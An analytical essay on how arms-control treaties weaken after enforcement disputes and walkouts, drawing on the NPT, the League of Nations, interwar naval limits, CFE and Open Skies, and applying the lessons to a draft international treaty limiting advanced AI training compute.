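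His argument exposes a weakness in the notice period. Three months' warning helps the other parties if a state gives notice before it starts building a weapon. A state that expects to be attacked as soon as it gives notice would do better to stay in the treaty, keep the inspectors out and announce its departure when it no longer fears the response. Ardestani is one legislator, and Rezaei maintained in September that Iran still observed a religious ban on nuclear weapons. But any government in Iran's position has the same incentive to delay giving notice.

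Iran's continued membership still benefits the other members. Iran remains legally obliged to accept safeguards, so the board can demand access without negotiating a new right to it, and inspectors still visit Bushehr. A formal exit would end those obligations and could push Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince has said it would match an Iranian bomb, towards a programme of its own. North Korea's withdrawal did not provoke a rival of this kind into leaving the treaty.

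The cases of North Korea and Iran make it hard to recommend either firmness or accommodation as a general rule. The 1994 agreement with North Korea froze a dangerous programme but left a violation unresolved. The strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. An enforcing state will misjudge the result if it considers only the destroyed equipment or only the inspectors' lost access.

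### Attempts to repair the review process

After the failure in 2022, the parties set up a working group on improving the review process. Many governments wanted the nuclear powers to report on their arsenals in more detail and then answer questions from the other members. The group met in July 2023 but could not agree on recommendations. At the last preparatory meeting, in 2025, an impasse over the same subject also ended work on a separate package of recommendations for the conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*. Reform of the process failed for a third time in 2026, when Russia, China and Iran refused it. All three attempts needed consensus, a rule that the reform was partly meant to make easier to work under.

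Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws a different lesson from the three deadlocks, arguing that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. This approach would have removed the sentence that blocked each of the last three drafts. It would be hard to follow, because Arab states regard the Middle East resolution as part of what they received for extending the treaty in 1995. Violations also tend to happen in particular places. Members would agree more easily at a conference that never mentioned Iran or North Korea, but many would question its purpose.

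The 2010 conference partly avoided the problem. Its president took responsibility for the section reviewing the previous five years, and the parties agreed only on the plan for future action. A president could use the same division to record that most members were concerned about a violation and that the accused state disagreed, without asking either side to endorse the other's view. In 2026, though, the United States wanted a statement on Iran from the conference itself, so a summary under Viet's name might not have satisfied it.

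Governments could also stop judging a review conference only by whether it produces a final document, which, as Hartwell and Spilman point out, the treaty does not require. They could then use the weeks in New York to question one another and settle smaller matters. But they might also send junior officials and make fewer promises. The Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) already describes the review process as becoming irrelevant.

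Voting would prevent a single state from blocking a decision, but it would not have made Iran admit inspectors in 2026 or the United States accept them in 2001. The IAEA's board had already voted to find Iran in breach, using technical evidence that a review conference does not have. The parties may do better to leave findings on individual violations to the board, as many of them already preferred when Stoiber wrote, and use the conference for matters that need the accused state's agreement.

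## Agreements that decayed after a walkout

Other agreements have fared worse than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has kept nearly all its members through seven failed review conferences and one announced withdrawal. Japan left the League of Nations in 1933 and a naval conference in London in 1936. Russia stopped observing the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007. The United States quit the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed a year later. Each time, the limits or inspections lost most of their force.

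A state that leaves after the other members stand firm may have left for another reason. Critics of firmness who cite these four cases therefore have to show that the state would have stayed if the others had given way. They also have to consider what its membership was worth, because the others lose little when a state that already ignores the rules leaves. The four agreements were chosen because they failed, so they show how agreements decay but not how often.

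### Japan and the League of Nations, 1931–1933

On 18 September 1931, Japanese army officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden in Manchuria, blamed Chinese soldiers and used it as a pretext to occupy the region. Japan and China both belonged to the League of Nations, whose founding treaty, the Covenant, committed members to respect one another's territory. China appealed to the League's Council, and in October thirteen Council members voted to ask Japan to withdraw its troops by mid-November. Japan cast the only vote against, which denied the resolution legal force under the unanimity rule, and its army kept advancing.

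In December the Council appointed a commission under a British peer, Lord Lytton, to investigate. While the commission was at work, Japan set up a puppet state in Manchuria called Manchukuo. The Lytton report, published in October 1932, concluded that Japan had not acted in legitimate self-defence and that Manchukuo had not grown out of a genuine independence movement. But it also acknowledged Japan's economic interests in Manchuria and recommended self-government for the region under Chinese sovereignty instead of simply returning to the old arrangement.

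The other members disagreed about what to do next. *After the Enquiry*, an account of how the League handled the report, describes a group of smaller states, including Sweden, Ireland, Switzerland, Czechoslovakia and Spain, that hoped for a swift decision against Japan. Britain and France instead tried to persuade Japan to make concessions. The small states had the most to fear from a precedent that let a strong country seize territory. Britain would have had to do much of the enforcing, and it had colonies and trade within reach of the Japanese navy.

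China had meanwhile moved the dispute from the Council to the Assembly, where every member had a seat. It did so under an article of the Covenant that did not count the disputing parties' votes, so Japan lost its veto. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report based on Lytton's by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. In it, the Assembly called on Japan to pull its troops back and on all members not to recognise Manchukuo.

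Yosuke Matsuoka, the chief Japanese delegate, said that Japan had reached the limit of its efforts to cooperate with the League, and led his delegation out of the hall. A newspaper cable that day, *League Meets*, noted that he had not made clear whether Japan would give up its membership. Japan gave notice on 27 March, and the withdrawal took effect two years later. Under the Covenant, a member could leave only if it had fulfilled its international obligations. Japan plainly had not, but the other members let it leave anyway.

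The League's members did not impose sanctions either. The Covenant required them to cut off trade with any state that went to war in violation of its procedures, and Japan invaded another Chinese province, Jehol, in the week of the vote. But neither Japan nor China had formally declared war, and the members never ruled that Japan had gone to war. The United States, Japan's most important export market, was outside the League, and few governments wanted to lose trade during the Depression. Britain banned arms sales to both countries, then lifted the ban after about two weeks.

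The League's membership peaked at 58 in late 1934, after the Soviet Union had joined and while Japan was still serving out its notice. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only 23 members when the League dissolved in April 1946. Germany had announced its departure in October 1933 in a dispute over its own armaments, and Italy left in 1937 after the League imposed partial sanctions for its conquest of Ethiopia. Both had their own grievances, so Japan's exit may not have caused them to leave. But they had seen that the other members would condemn a conquest without doing anything to reverse it.

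#### Would giving way have kept Japan in?

Accommodating Japan would probably have kept it in the League, at least for a while. Japan stayed for the seventeen months in which the League put off a judgment, and the vote triggered its exit. Shortly before the vote, according to Time's *The League*, the Japanese cabinet advised the emperor that Japan must withdraw if the Assembly adopted the report.

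Japan had conquered Manchuria while it was a member of the League of Nations, so membership was restraining it very little. To keep Japan in, the other members would have had to drop their findings or accept Manchukuo, and the Covenant would then have protected nobody. In the formula for choosing between a firm stand and accommodation, the chance of departure was close to 100 per cent, but the loss from departure was small because Japan was already acting with little restraint.

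The verdict led most governments to refuse to recognise Manchukuo for as long as it existed. But the enforcing states did not intend to go further, so they lost a member without imposing a penalty that might have changed Japan's policy. A divided coalition can easily end up in this position, because condemnation is the only penalty its reluctant members will support.

The United States faced a smaller version of the same choice. In a telegram in the U.S. State Department's records, American diplomats asked Washington whether it was better to keep Japan in the separate Disarmament Conference, particularly for naval matters, or to have a complete break. They noted that a Japanese naval delegate, Nagano, was anxious to remain in Geneva. Three years later, Admiral Nagano led Japan's delegation out of the London naval conference.

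### Naval limitation, 1934–1939

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers and the size of individual ships. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted totals in the ratio 5:5:3, and a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended limits to smaller warships. Many Japanese officers regarded the ratios as humiliating and dangerous. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how their opposition grew into a violent clash within the navy over the 1930 treaty. In January 1934 the navy minister, Admiral Osumi, told parliament that Japan would demand a change in the ratios and considered parity necessary for its defence (*Japan's Naval Ambition*, Taranaki Daily News, 1934).

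The three navies had different jobs, so parity would not necessarily have been fair. If the United States had to keep two-fifths of its fleet in the Atlantic, the 5:3 ratio would leave it with 3 units in the Pacific against Japan's 3. Under parity, it would still have 3 there, but Japan would have 5. Norman Davis (1936), who led the American delegation, argued on these grounds in his *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* to the Senate that parity for Japan would amount to superiority.

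Britain was more flexible than the United States. During preliminary talks in London in late 1934, it explored a compromise that would have recognised Japan as an equal in principle while Japan promised to build less in practice. Opinion in the United States was divided. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, complained in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934) that an American senator had recommended granting parity to avoid a future war. He wrote that the Japanese press spread such remarks widely and that readers took them as evidence that American diplomacy was a bluff.

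The American and British governments refused parity, and on 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was ending the Washington treaty. Most multilateral treaties survive one party's withdrawal, but Japan's notice ended this one for every party after 31 December 1936. In a note explaining the decision, published as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador in Washington wrote that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, that none had agreed, and that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy.

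The main conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", under which each navy could build up to the same total. On 15 January 1936 the other delegations explained their objections one by one, and Japan announced it was leaving. Its spokesman blamed "the adamant opposition of the other delegates", according to the newspaper report *Japan Withdraws*. The committee met again the next day without Japan. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, people took the news calmly at the time, and The Washington Post found "no cause for excitement".

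#### The escalator clauses

Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. It limited how large each ship could be, but no longer how many ships a navy could have. Battleships could displace up to 35,000 tons, aircraft carriers 23,000 and submarines 2,000. Each party also had to announce its building programme every year and give details of each ship at least four months before starting to build it. Italy, angry about the League's sanctions over Ethiopia, stayed out at first.

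The three powers knew that Japan might build larger ships than they could, so they wrote in ways to respond without abandoning the treaty. The text, reproduced as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains several of these "escalator" clauses:

| Trigger | What the parties could do |
|---|---|
| A party to the Washington treaty fails to accept 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 | The limit on battleship guns rises to 16 inches |
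| A non-party authorises, builds or acquires a ship above the size limits | Any party may exceed the limits as far as it thinks its security requires, after giving reasons and consulting the others for three months |
| Any country's cruiser building materially affects a party's security | That party may build larger cruisers, and so may the others |
| A party goes to war | It may suspend any or all of its obligations |

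Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its next battleships and kept them, so its guns were smaller than the new limit allowed.

In February 1938 Japan refused to tell the United States what warships it was building. British, French and American officials then met in London to discuss larger battleships. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that the Japanese ambassador had privately asked what assurances would satisfy them. The British replied that Japan would have to state that it was building nothing above the treaty limits, give figures for its largest ships and guns, and warn the others before changing its plans. The British did not expect anything to come of this.

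The French representative said that his government could not be certain that Japan was building oversized battleships, and warned that the first departure from the treaty would harm the powers that observed it. France also faced Germany and Italy in European waters, and they were more likely than Japan to copy any new limit. Britain and the United States went ahead despite the French objections.

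On 30 June 1938 the three signed a protocol raising the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three could agree on (Hansard 1938). He added that Britain would keep its own ships to 40,000 tons for the time being and that Germany had signed a similar protocol. Italy joined that December, according to the UK Parliament's record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

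The suspicion was correct. Japan had started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. The new limit was far below the *Yamato*'s tonnage, but it let the remaining parties respond without starting an unlimited arms race among themselves. Britain suspended its obligations when war began in Europe in September 1939, which ended what was left of the treaty.

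#### A decision made before the talks

Japan's navy had decided to leave the treaty before the talks began, so firmness in the talks did little to cause the departure. The World War II Multimedia Database records that the American naval attaché in Tokyo told his superiors on 7 September 1934 that Japan would denounce the Washington treaty before the end of the year. The talks opened on 24 October, and Japanese designers began work on the *Yamato* at about the same time.

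A face-saving offer might have helped the moderates. Another U.S. State Department document describes a group of senior officers, including Nagano, who hoped to soften the demands of younger men. The younger men wanted to end all treaty limits if they could not have parity. The document suggests that Osumi may have backed the hardliners partly to keep peace in the fleet. But Osumi had also been forcing supporters of the 1930 treaty into retirement, so few people were left to accept a compromise on Japan's behalf.

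Grew had expected firmness to succeed. In the same dispatch of December 1934, he called his view "guesswork" but predicted that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments". The army and navy took about 47 per cent of the national budget, and the national debt was nearly as large as a recent estimate of national income. He expected Japan to offer a compromise within two years, or at least once the United States had built all the ships the treaty allowed it, but Japan never did. He was right about Japan's finances, but the same dispatch described plots to assassinate ministers and armed forces capable of overriding the government, so financial strain could not be relied on to restrain it.

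Only parity would have kept Japan in, and granting it would have meant replacing the limits. The old ratios would probably have ended anyway. Davis told the Senate that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue them.

The old limits would have been worth keeping, above all for Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Japan gained important strategic benefits from them, although its naval leaders did not see it that way. The United States had not built up to its quota, and once it began building without limits in 1940, Japan could not keep pace. A treaty that gave Japan parity would have been worth much less to the other powers, because it would have confirmed Japan's superiority in the western Pacific just as its army was expanding into China.

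### Conventional forces in Europe, 2007–2023

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), in force since 1992, limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the former Soviet bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its thirty parties exchanged detailed data every year and inspected one another's bases. By 2007 they had cut more than 60,000 weapons, according to the OSCE's *Extraordinary Conference of States Parties to CFE Treaty ends in Vienna* (2007).

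The limits applied to two blocs, but one had dissolved and several of its former members had joined NATO. At a summit in Istanbul in 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty that set limits for each country instead. At the same summit, Russia promised to withdraw its troops from Moldova and close some of its bases in Georgia. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept those promises.

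Russia ratified the adapted treaty in 2004. It called the condition "absurd", the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported, and complained that Slovenia and the three Baltic states had entered NATO without accepting any limits under the treaty. Those four countries could not join the treaty until the adapted version took effect. Each side therefore accused the other of holding up the treaty, though only Russia had soldiers in another country against that country's wishes.

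NATO kept a common position in public, but according to the Jamestown Foundation, some German diplomats privately tried to reinterpret the Istanbul promises. By 2007 Russia had nearly completed most of its withdrawal from Georgia but refused outright to leave Moldova, where it had fewer than 2,000 soldiers. Moldova opposed any bargain at its expense, and NATO supported it.

In June 2007 Russia called an emergency conference in Vienna, the first in the treaty's history. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Wants a Wholly Different Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe* reports that Western governments had expected Russia to repeat its demand for ratification and hoped to satisfy it with creative wording about Moldova. Russia asked for much more, including lower ceilings for NATO and an end to the special limits on Russian forces near the country's northern and southern borders.

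The 22 NATO members in the treaty offered a draft final document, attached to NATO's *Statement by Italian Delegation at CFE Extraordinary Conference* (2007). In it they praised the treaty, promised to seek the earliest possible ratification of the adapted version and proposed a seminar and a second conference that autumn, but they still called for Russia to fulfil the remaining Istanbul commitments. The conference ended without a joint statement. *Russia fails in arms treaty overhaul* (The Financial Express, 2007) quotes Anatoly Antonov, the head of the Russian delegation, as saying afterwards, "No one listened to us. They continued to admonish us."

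#### Sixteen years of decline

Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 12 December 2007 and stopped sending data or accepting inspectors. The treaty let parties withdraw but had no clause allowing suspension. The other parties kept complying and sending Russia their data for four more years, hoping Russia would return.

They also softened their terms in 2008, when NATO offered to begin ratifying the adapted treaty while Russia was still withdrawing troops, so that neither side would have to move first. That August, Russia went to war with Georgia, then recognised two breakaway Georgian regions as independent states and kept troops there. Another attempt at a settlement failed in 2011.

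In November 2011 the United States announced that it would no longer give Russia data or accept Russian inspectors, and the other NATO members did the same. They all continued to observe the CFE treaty towards everyone else. This resembled the one-to-one suspension that the Vienna Convention allows after a serious breach. It suited the CFE because withholding data from Russia did not endanger any other party.

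Russia stopped attending the consultative meetings of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in March 2015. It gave formal notice of withdrawal in 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the withdrawal took effect on 7 November. The NATO members responded by suspending the treaty altogether.

#### The price of 2,000 soldiers

This case offers the most support for accommodation. NATO could have ratified the adapted treaty in 2006 or 2007, when Russia had nearly finished leaving its Georgian bases, and kept inspectors in Russia in exchange for tolerating a small Russian garrison in Moldova. The concession would have hurt Moldova but had very little effect on most NATO members. Other governments with unwanted Russian troops on their territory would have concluded that NATO might tolerate those troops too.

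But Russia's demands in Vienna suggest that ratification alone would not have satisfied it for long. The adapted treaty also required a country's consent before foreign forces could stay on its territory. Russia would have been violating that rule in Georgia from August 2008, and NATO would have faced the same argument over a more serious breach. If NATO had accommodated Russia in 2007, Russia would probably still have suspended its participation, but later.

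The numerical limits were not worth a large concession, because European armies had shrunk after the Cold War for reasons unrelated to the treaty, and both sides were well below their ceilings. The inspections and data were worth more, because they let smaller countries check on Russian forces for themselves. But they would probably not have stopped the invasions of Georgia or Ukraine. Satellite images showed Russian troops massing around Ukraine in late 2021, and that warning did not prevent the war.

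### The Open Skies Treaty, 2020–2021

In the first three cases, the accused state left. The enforcing state can leave too, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty over Russian violations.

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. Each member has a yearly quota of flights, and none may declare any area off limits. The treaty does not restrict weapons, so members stood to lose information rather than arms limits. It had 34 parties before the American exit, and Ian Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, puts the number of flights since 2002 at more than 1,500.

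The United States objected to Russian limits on flights in a few places. From 2010 Russia barred flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two Georgian regions. The treaty forbids flights that close to a country outside it, and Russia counted the two regions as independent countries. From 2014 Russia also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to a total length of 500 kilometres. Russia said it did this because a Polish flight had endangered civil aircraft.

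The United States retaliated within the treaty in 2017 by shortening the flights Russia could make over Hawaii, among other restrictions. Russia then reduced the number of airfields open to American planes. In 2018 the members could not agree on quotas because of a dispute over Georgia, and no regular flights took place. That year the State Department formally declared Russia in violation for the first time, after more than a decade of reports that only expressed concern.

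European allies shared the complaints but wanted to stay. Twelve governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, regretted the American decision and promised to stay in the treaty. Jim Mattis, while US defence secretary, had also judged the treaty to be in the national interest despite the violations, according to Business Insider's *European allies watch with 'regret' as Trump ditches a treaty*. The United States needed the flights less because its satellites could photograph much of what aircraft flown under the treaty could, while most European governments had few satellites or none.

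On 21 May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty in six months, but said it might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Russia denied any violation. The timing ensured that the United States would be out before a new president could take office. *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that the withdrawal took effect on 22 November "despite domestic and international pressure".

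#### From one exit to the next

For a few months, the treaty seemed likely to survive. Its members held the conference the treaty requires after any notice of withdrawal, and in October they agreed on flights for 2021. Russia replaced the flights it had planned over the United States with flights over Europe.

After the United States left the treaty, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their pictures to the United States. Russia asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not do so and that they would allow flights over American bases in Europe. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes how Russia first took these requests to the treaty's commission in Vienna, then abruptly demanded a legally binding answer within ten days, by 1 January 2021. Sixteen European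 states refused but offered to keep talking.

Russia began its domestic procedures for leaving on 15 January 2021 and said for months afterwards that it might reconsider if the United States came back. As a candidate, President Biden had condemned the US withdrawal. But in March the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty "that Russia continues to violate" would send the "wrong message", and on 27 May the administration informed Russia that it would not return. Russia gave notice on 18 June and left on 18 December.

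The other 32 parties pledged to carry on, but they had lost the main reason for flying. Almost a third of all past flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and Canada had made more than half of its flights there. NATO members do not fly over one another. At the end of 2021 the parties had still not agreed on quotas for 2022.

In the threshold model, this was a cascade of two withdrawals. The American departure removed Russia's reason to stay. The cascade stopped there because no other member depended on flights over either country enough to leave once it lost them.

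#### Two chances to keep the treaty

The United States could have tolerated the violations with little harm, since they affected small areas. Pressure within the treaty may also have been working. In February 2020 Russia allowed a joint American, Estonian and Lithuanian flight of 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, the first to exceed Russia's limit since 2014. Davis notes that Russia may have timed this to influence the American debate. Even so, an enforcing state that leaves just as the accused state starts to yield gives up its best means of winning further concessions.

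The United States might have left the Open Skies Treaty even if Russia had fully complied. President Trump had already withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and opponents of Open Skies also argued that satellites had made it obsolete. Russia's violations gave the administration a legal and political case for leaving, but they were probably not its only reason.

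An American return to the treaty was more likely to have kept Russia in than a European promise about data, since Russian officials had said publicly that they would respond to a return. But those officials also refused any special procedure to make returning easier, and Biden would have needed two-thirds of the Senate or a disputed legal shortcut. The Europeans could have promised in writing to share the treaty's data only with members, which would have given up nothing new because the treaty already restricts the data this way. But President Putin had said on 17 December 2020 that flights by NATO members would make everything available to the United States, and a written promise could not have removed that suspicion.

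If the United States and Russia had both stayed in the Open Skies Treaty, the benefit might have been brief, because Russia invaded Ukraine two months after its exit. But flights in the winter of 2021–22 would have given European governments their own pictures of the Russian build-up when several of them doubted American warnings. The pictures would not have shown whether Russia meant to attack, and Russia could have found reasons to refuse the flights.

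### How quickly the limits went

Agreements decayed fastest when they depended on the departing state. Open Skies lost most of its purpose in thirteen months because most of the information its members wanted came from flights over Russia and the United States. CFE members could keep inspecting one another for years after Russia stopped, and they had no urgent need to build more tanks. The naval treaties fell between these two cases. The other powers could not keep to fixed totals while Japan built freely, but they preserved some limits on ship size for nearly three years after the old treaties expired.

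Early concessions might have delayed the walkout in three of the cases, but there is no good evidence that a concession in any of them would have kept the state in the agreement for long with the original rules intact. The Open Skies Treaty comes closest to providing such evidence, but the state trying to enforce it was the first to leave.

| Agreement | Cause of the walkout | Speed | Result | Did firmness cause the exit? |
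|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations Covenant | The Assembly's verdict on Japan's seizure of Manchuria | Notice a month after the vote; membership ended two years later | Japan kept Manchuria and invaded more of China; the League lost authority, then members | Yes, but Japan was already ignoring the rules |
| Naval treaties | Refusal of Japan's demand for parity | All limits on total tonnage gone two years after notice; size limits loosened 18 months after that | A weaker treaty among the others until war in 1939 | Hardly; the navy had decided before the talks |
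| Conventional forces in Europe | NATO's refusal to ratify until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova | Suspension six months after the conference; withdrawal almost 16 years later | Inspections in Russia stopped; the others kept the treaty going until 2023 | Partly; ratification might have delayed it |
| Open Skies | American complaints of Russian violations, then Russia's fear that allies would share data | United States out six months after notice; Russia out 13 months later | 32 members left, with no flights over Russia or the United States | The first exit was itself the firm act, and it led to the second |

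## How an enforcement dispute could break a treaty limiting advanced AI

A treaty limiting advanced AI would depend on the United States and China even more than the Open Skies Treaty depended on the United States and Russia. No such treaty is in force, so any account of how one would collapse has to rely on drafts, models and older agreements. But one draft is detailed enough to trace a dispute clause by clause and identify where the parties would be unable to agree.

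### The most detailed draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary. The treaty would stop states from building artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they could do so safely. That might take decades. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

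The drafters would have preferred to limit what AI models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limited the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which inspectors can estimate from the chips involved.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
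| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned |

Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100s, which are powerful AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training on them would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in about two years. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would prevent companies from repeating training they had already done by 2025. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days.

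An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can act only if both agree. A technical body does the monitoring, but either Council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body can act alone to change the limits, but only for thirty days.

Article XII, on enforcement, lets any party with credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must explain its action publicly and stop once the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action.

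Under Article XIV, the Council can amend the agreement by consensus of its own members, without the consent of the other parties. Those parties get a review conference every three years to assess how the agreement is working. The article gives the conference no power to penalize anyone and no procedure for making decisions.

Article XV lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, the same test as in the NPT. But the state must give twelve months' notice, four times as long as the NPT requires. During that time it must hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still face protective actions after it leaves.

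The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This version sets the same limits on training but distributes power very differently.

| Subject | Scher and colleagues | Book website |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | Fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
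| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Needs consensus in the Council | Needs a majority in the Council |
| Finding a violation | Needs consensus in the Council | Needs a majority in the Council |
| Approving training between the limits | Either power's inspector can refuse | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time |
| Meetings of all parties | A review conference every three years | The same, plus a conference at least once a year |
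| Amendments | The Council decides | Any party can propose one, and any party can defeat it |

The last row follows the website's *Article XIV*. Its *Article XV* has the same notice period and the same surrender of chips.

The website's version would let a Council majority find against the United States or China, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's parties outvoted Syria and Russia, so the two powers would be less likely to accept it. Scher and colleagues argue that their small Council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and that an agreement is easier to update when few states have to agree.

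### A hidden training run

The following hypothetical dispute takes place under the draft by Scher and colleagues, shortly before the first review conference. The accused state, X, is a close American ally.

Inspectors report that 5,000 H100s at a declared data centre in X drew far more power than the declared work would need. They estimate that the chips performed 3 × 10²⁴ operations in two weeks, three times the upper limit. Article IV requires a party that discovers such a run to halt and report it. If X's government found that a company had disguised the run, it could end the matter by handing over the model and punishing the company.

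However, Article II gives X a reason to deny the training run. It treats unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. Admitting the run would therefore provide the legal grounds for protective actions against X. Drafters could remove this incentive by exempting violations that a government reports promptly.

X says that the chips were running an existing model to answer users' requests and that a company misreported the load. China files a complaint under Article XI. X must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. It sends activity logs but withholds the company's code as a trade secret. The inspectors can't tell from the logs whether X is lying.

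Article VII perhaps offers the best chance to keep the dispute from escalating. It requires a facility to shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing. X could accept a temporary shutdown without admitting wrongdoing, while the inspectors reran the declared work elsewhere and compared the power it used. But the United States could veto the technical body's decision to order the shutdown.

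China then asks to inspect a warehouse where it thinks X has hidden copies of the model. If the Council approved, X would have to open the building within 24 hours. The United States considers the evidence thin and refuses, which blocks the inspection under Article X. Its refusal also prevents the Council from finding a violation or calling for sanctions under Article XI. On the website's fifteen-member Council, eight votes would have been enough for any of these decisions.

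Although the Council is deadlocked, Article XII allows each party to act against X on its own judgement of the evidence. China bans exports to X and warns that it may disable the data centre. The United States calls this an abuse of the article. The Council is supposed to review protective actions, but it cannot rule against China without China's agreement. The consensus rule has therefore prevented a joint penalty but left each power free to impose its own without effective review.

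When the review conference opens, most parties want to condemn X. If they follow the NPT's custom of adopting texts by consensus, X can block the final document by itself. They could still record the accusation and X's denial in a summary under the conference president's name.

X next threatens to withdraw, citing the Chinese export ban as the extraordinary event. Formal notice would give the others a year to bargain, and X could revoke it at any time. But under Article XV, X would also have to give up its chips. A government that wanted to keep them would do better to shut out the inspectors and remain a party in breach, as Iran has done under the NPT. The requirement to surrender chips may therefore encourage governments to suspend compliance unlawfully instead of withdrawing.

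By now China suspects that American companies have seen the results of the hidden run. It reassembles research teams and plans a large run of its own. Article I forbids parties even to seek to develop superintelligence, so the plan may already be a violation, but China calls it a precaution. China could also argue that X's breach has radically changed its position, which under the Vienna Convention would allow it to suspend its obligations. American intelligence notices the preparations, and the United States begins its own.

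In the threshold model, each power would stay only while the other did, so one departure would end the treaty. The last chance to stop comes before either power starts training. If both keep admitting each other's inspectors, each can see that the other's chips are not yet doing anything forbidden, and neither has to move first out of fear. A power that expelled the inspectors to protest the other's conduct would remove the best evidence of its own restraint.

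### When cheating pays

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Wagman (2026) adds a condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, which is that each side needs enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

A simple model shows how much confidence rival states need in an agreement to limit AI. In *Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, part of a study of security devices built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider two states that have made such an agreement. Each can comply or cheat in secret. Once one catches the other cheating, it abandons the limits too, and both race to develop AI.

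The value of continued cooperation is set at 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI, count as 0. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. A state keeps to the agreement if

*V* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

A country stays in the treaty when the added danger of a race outweighs its better chance of winning one. Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and at least 10 per cent for the chance of catastrophe. The second figure is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, half of whom put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. An uncontrolled race would presumably be more dangerous than the survey's overall figure suggests.

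With these values, cheating pays only if the first cheater's chance of winning is above 74 per cent. The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, a state would cheat even if its rival found out at once and the two then raced as equals. Inspections cannot preserve an agreement between governments that value winning so highly, unless those governments also come to fear the race more.

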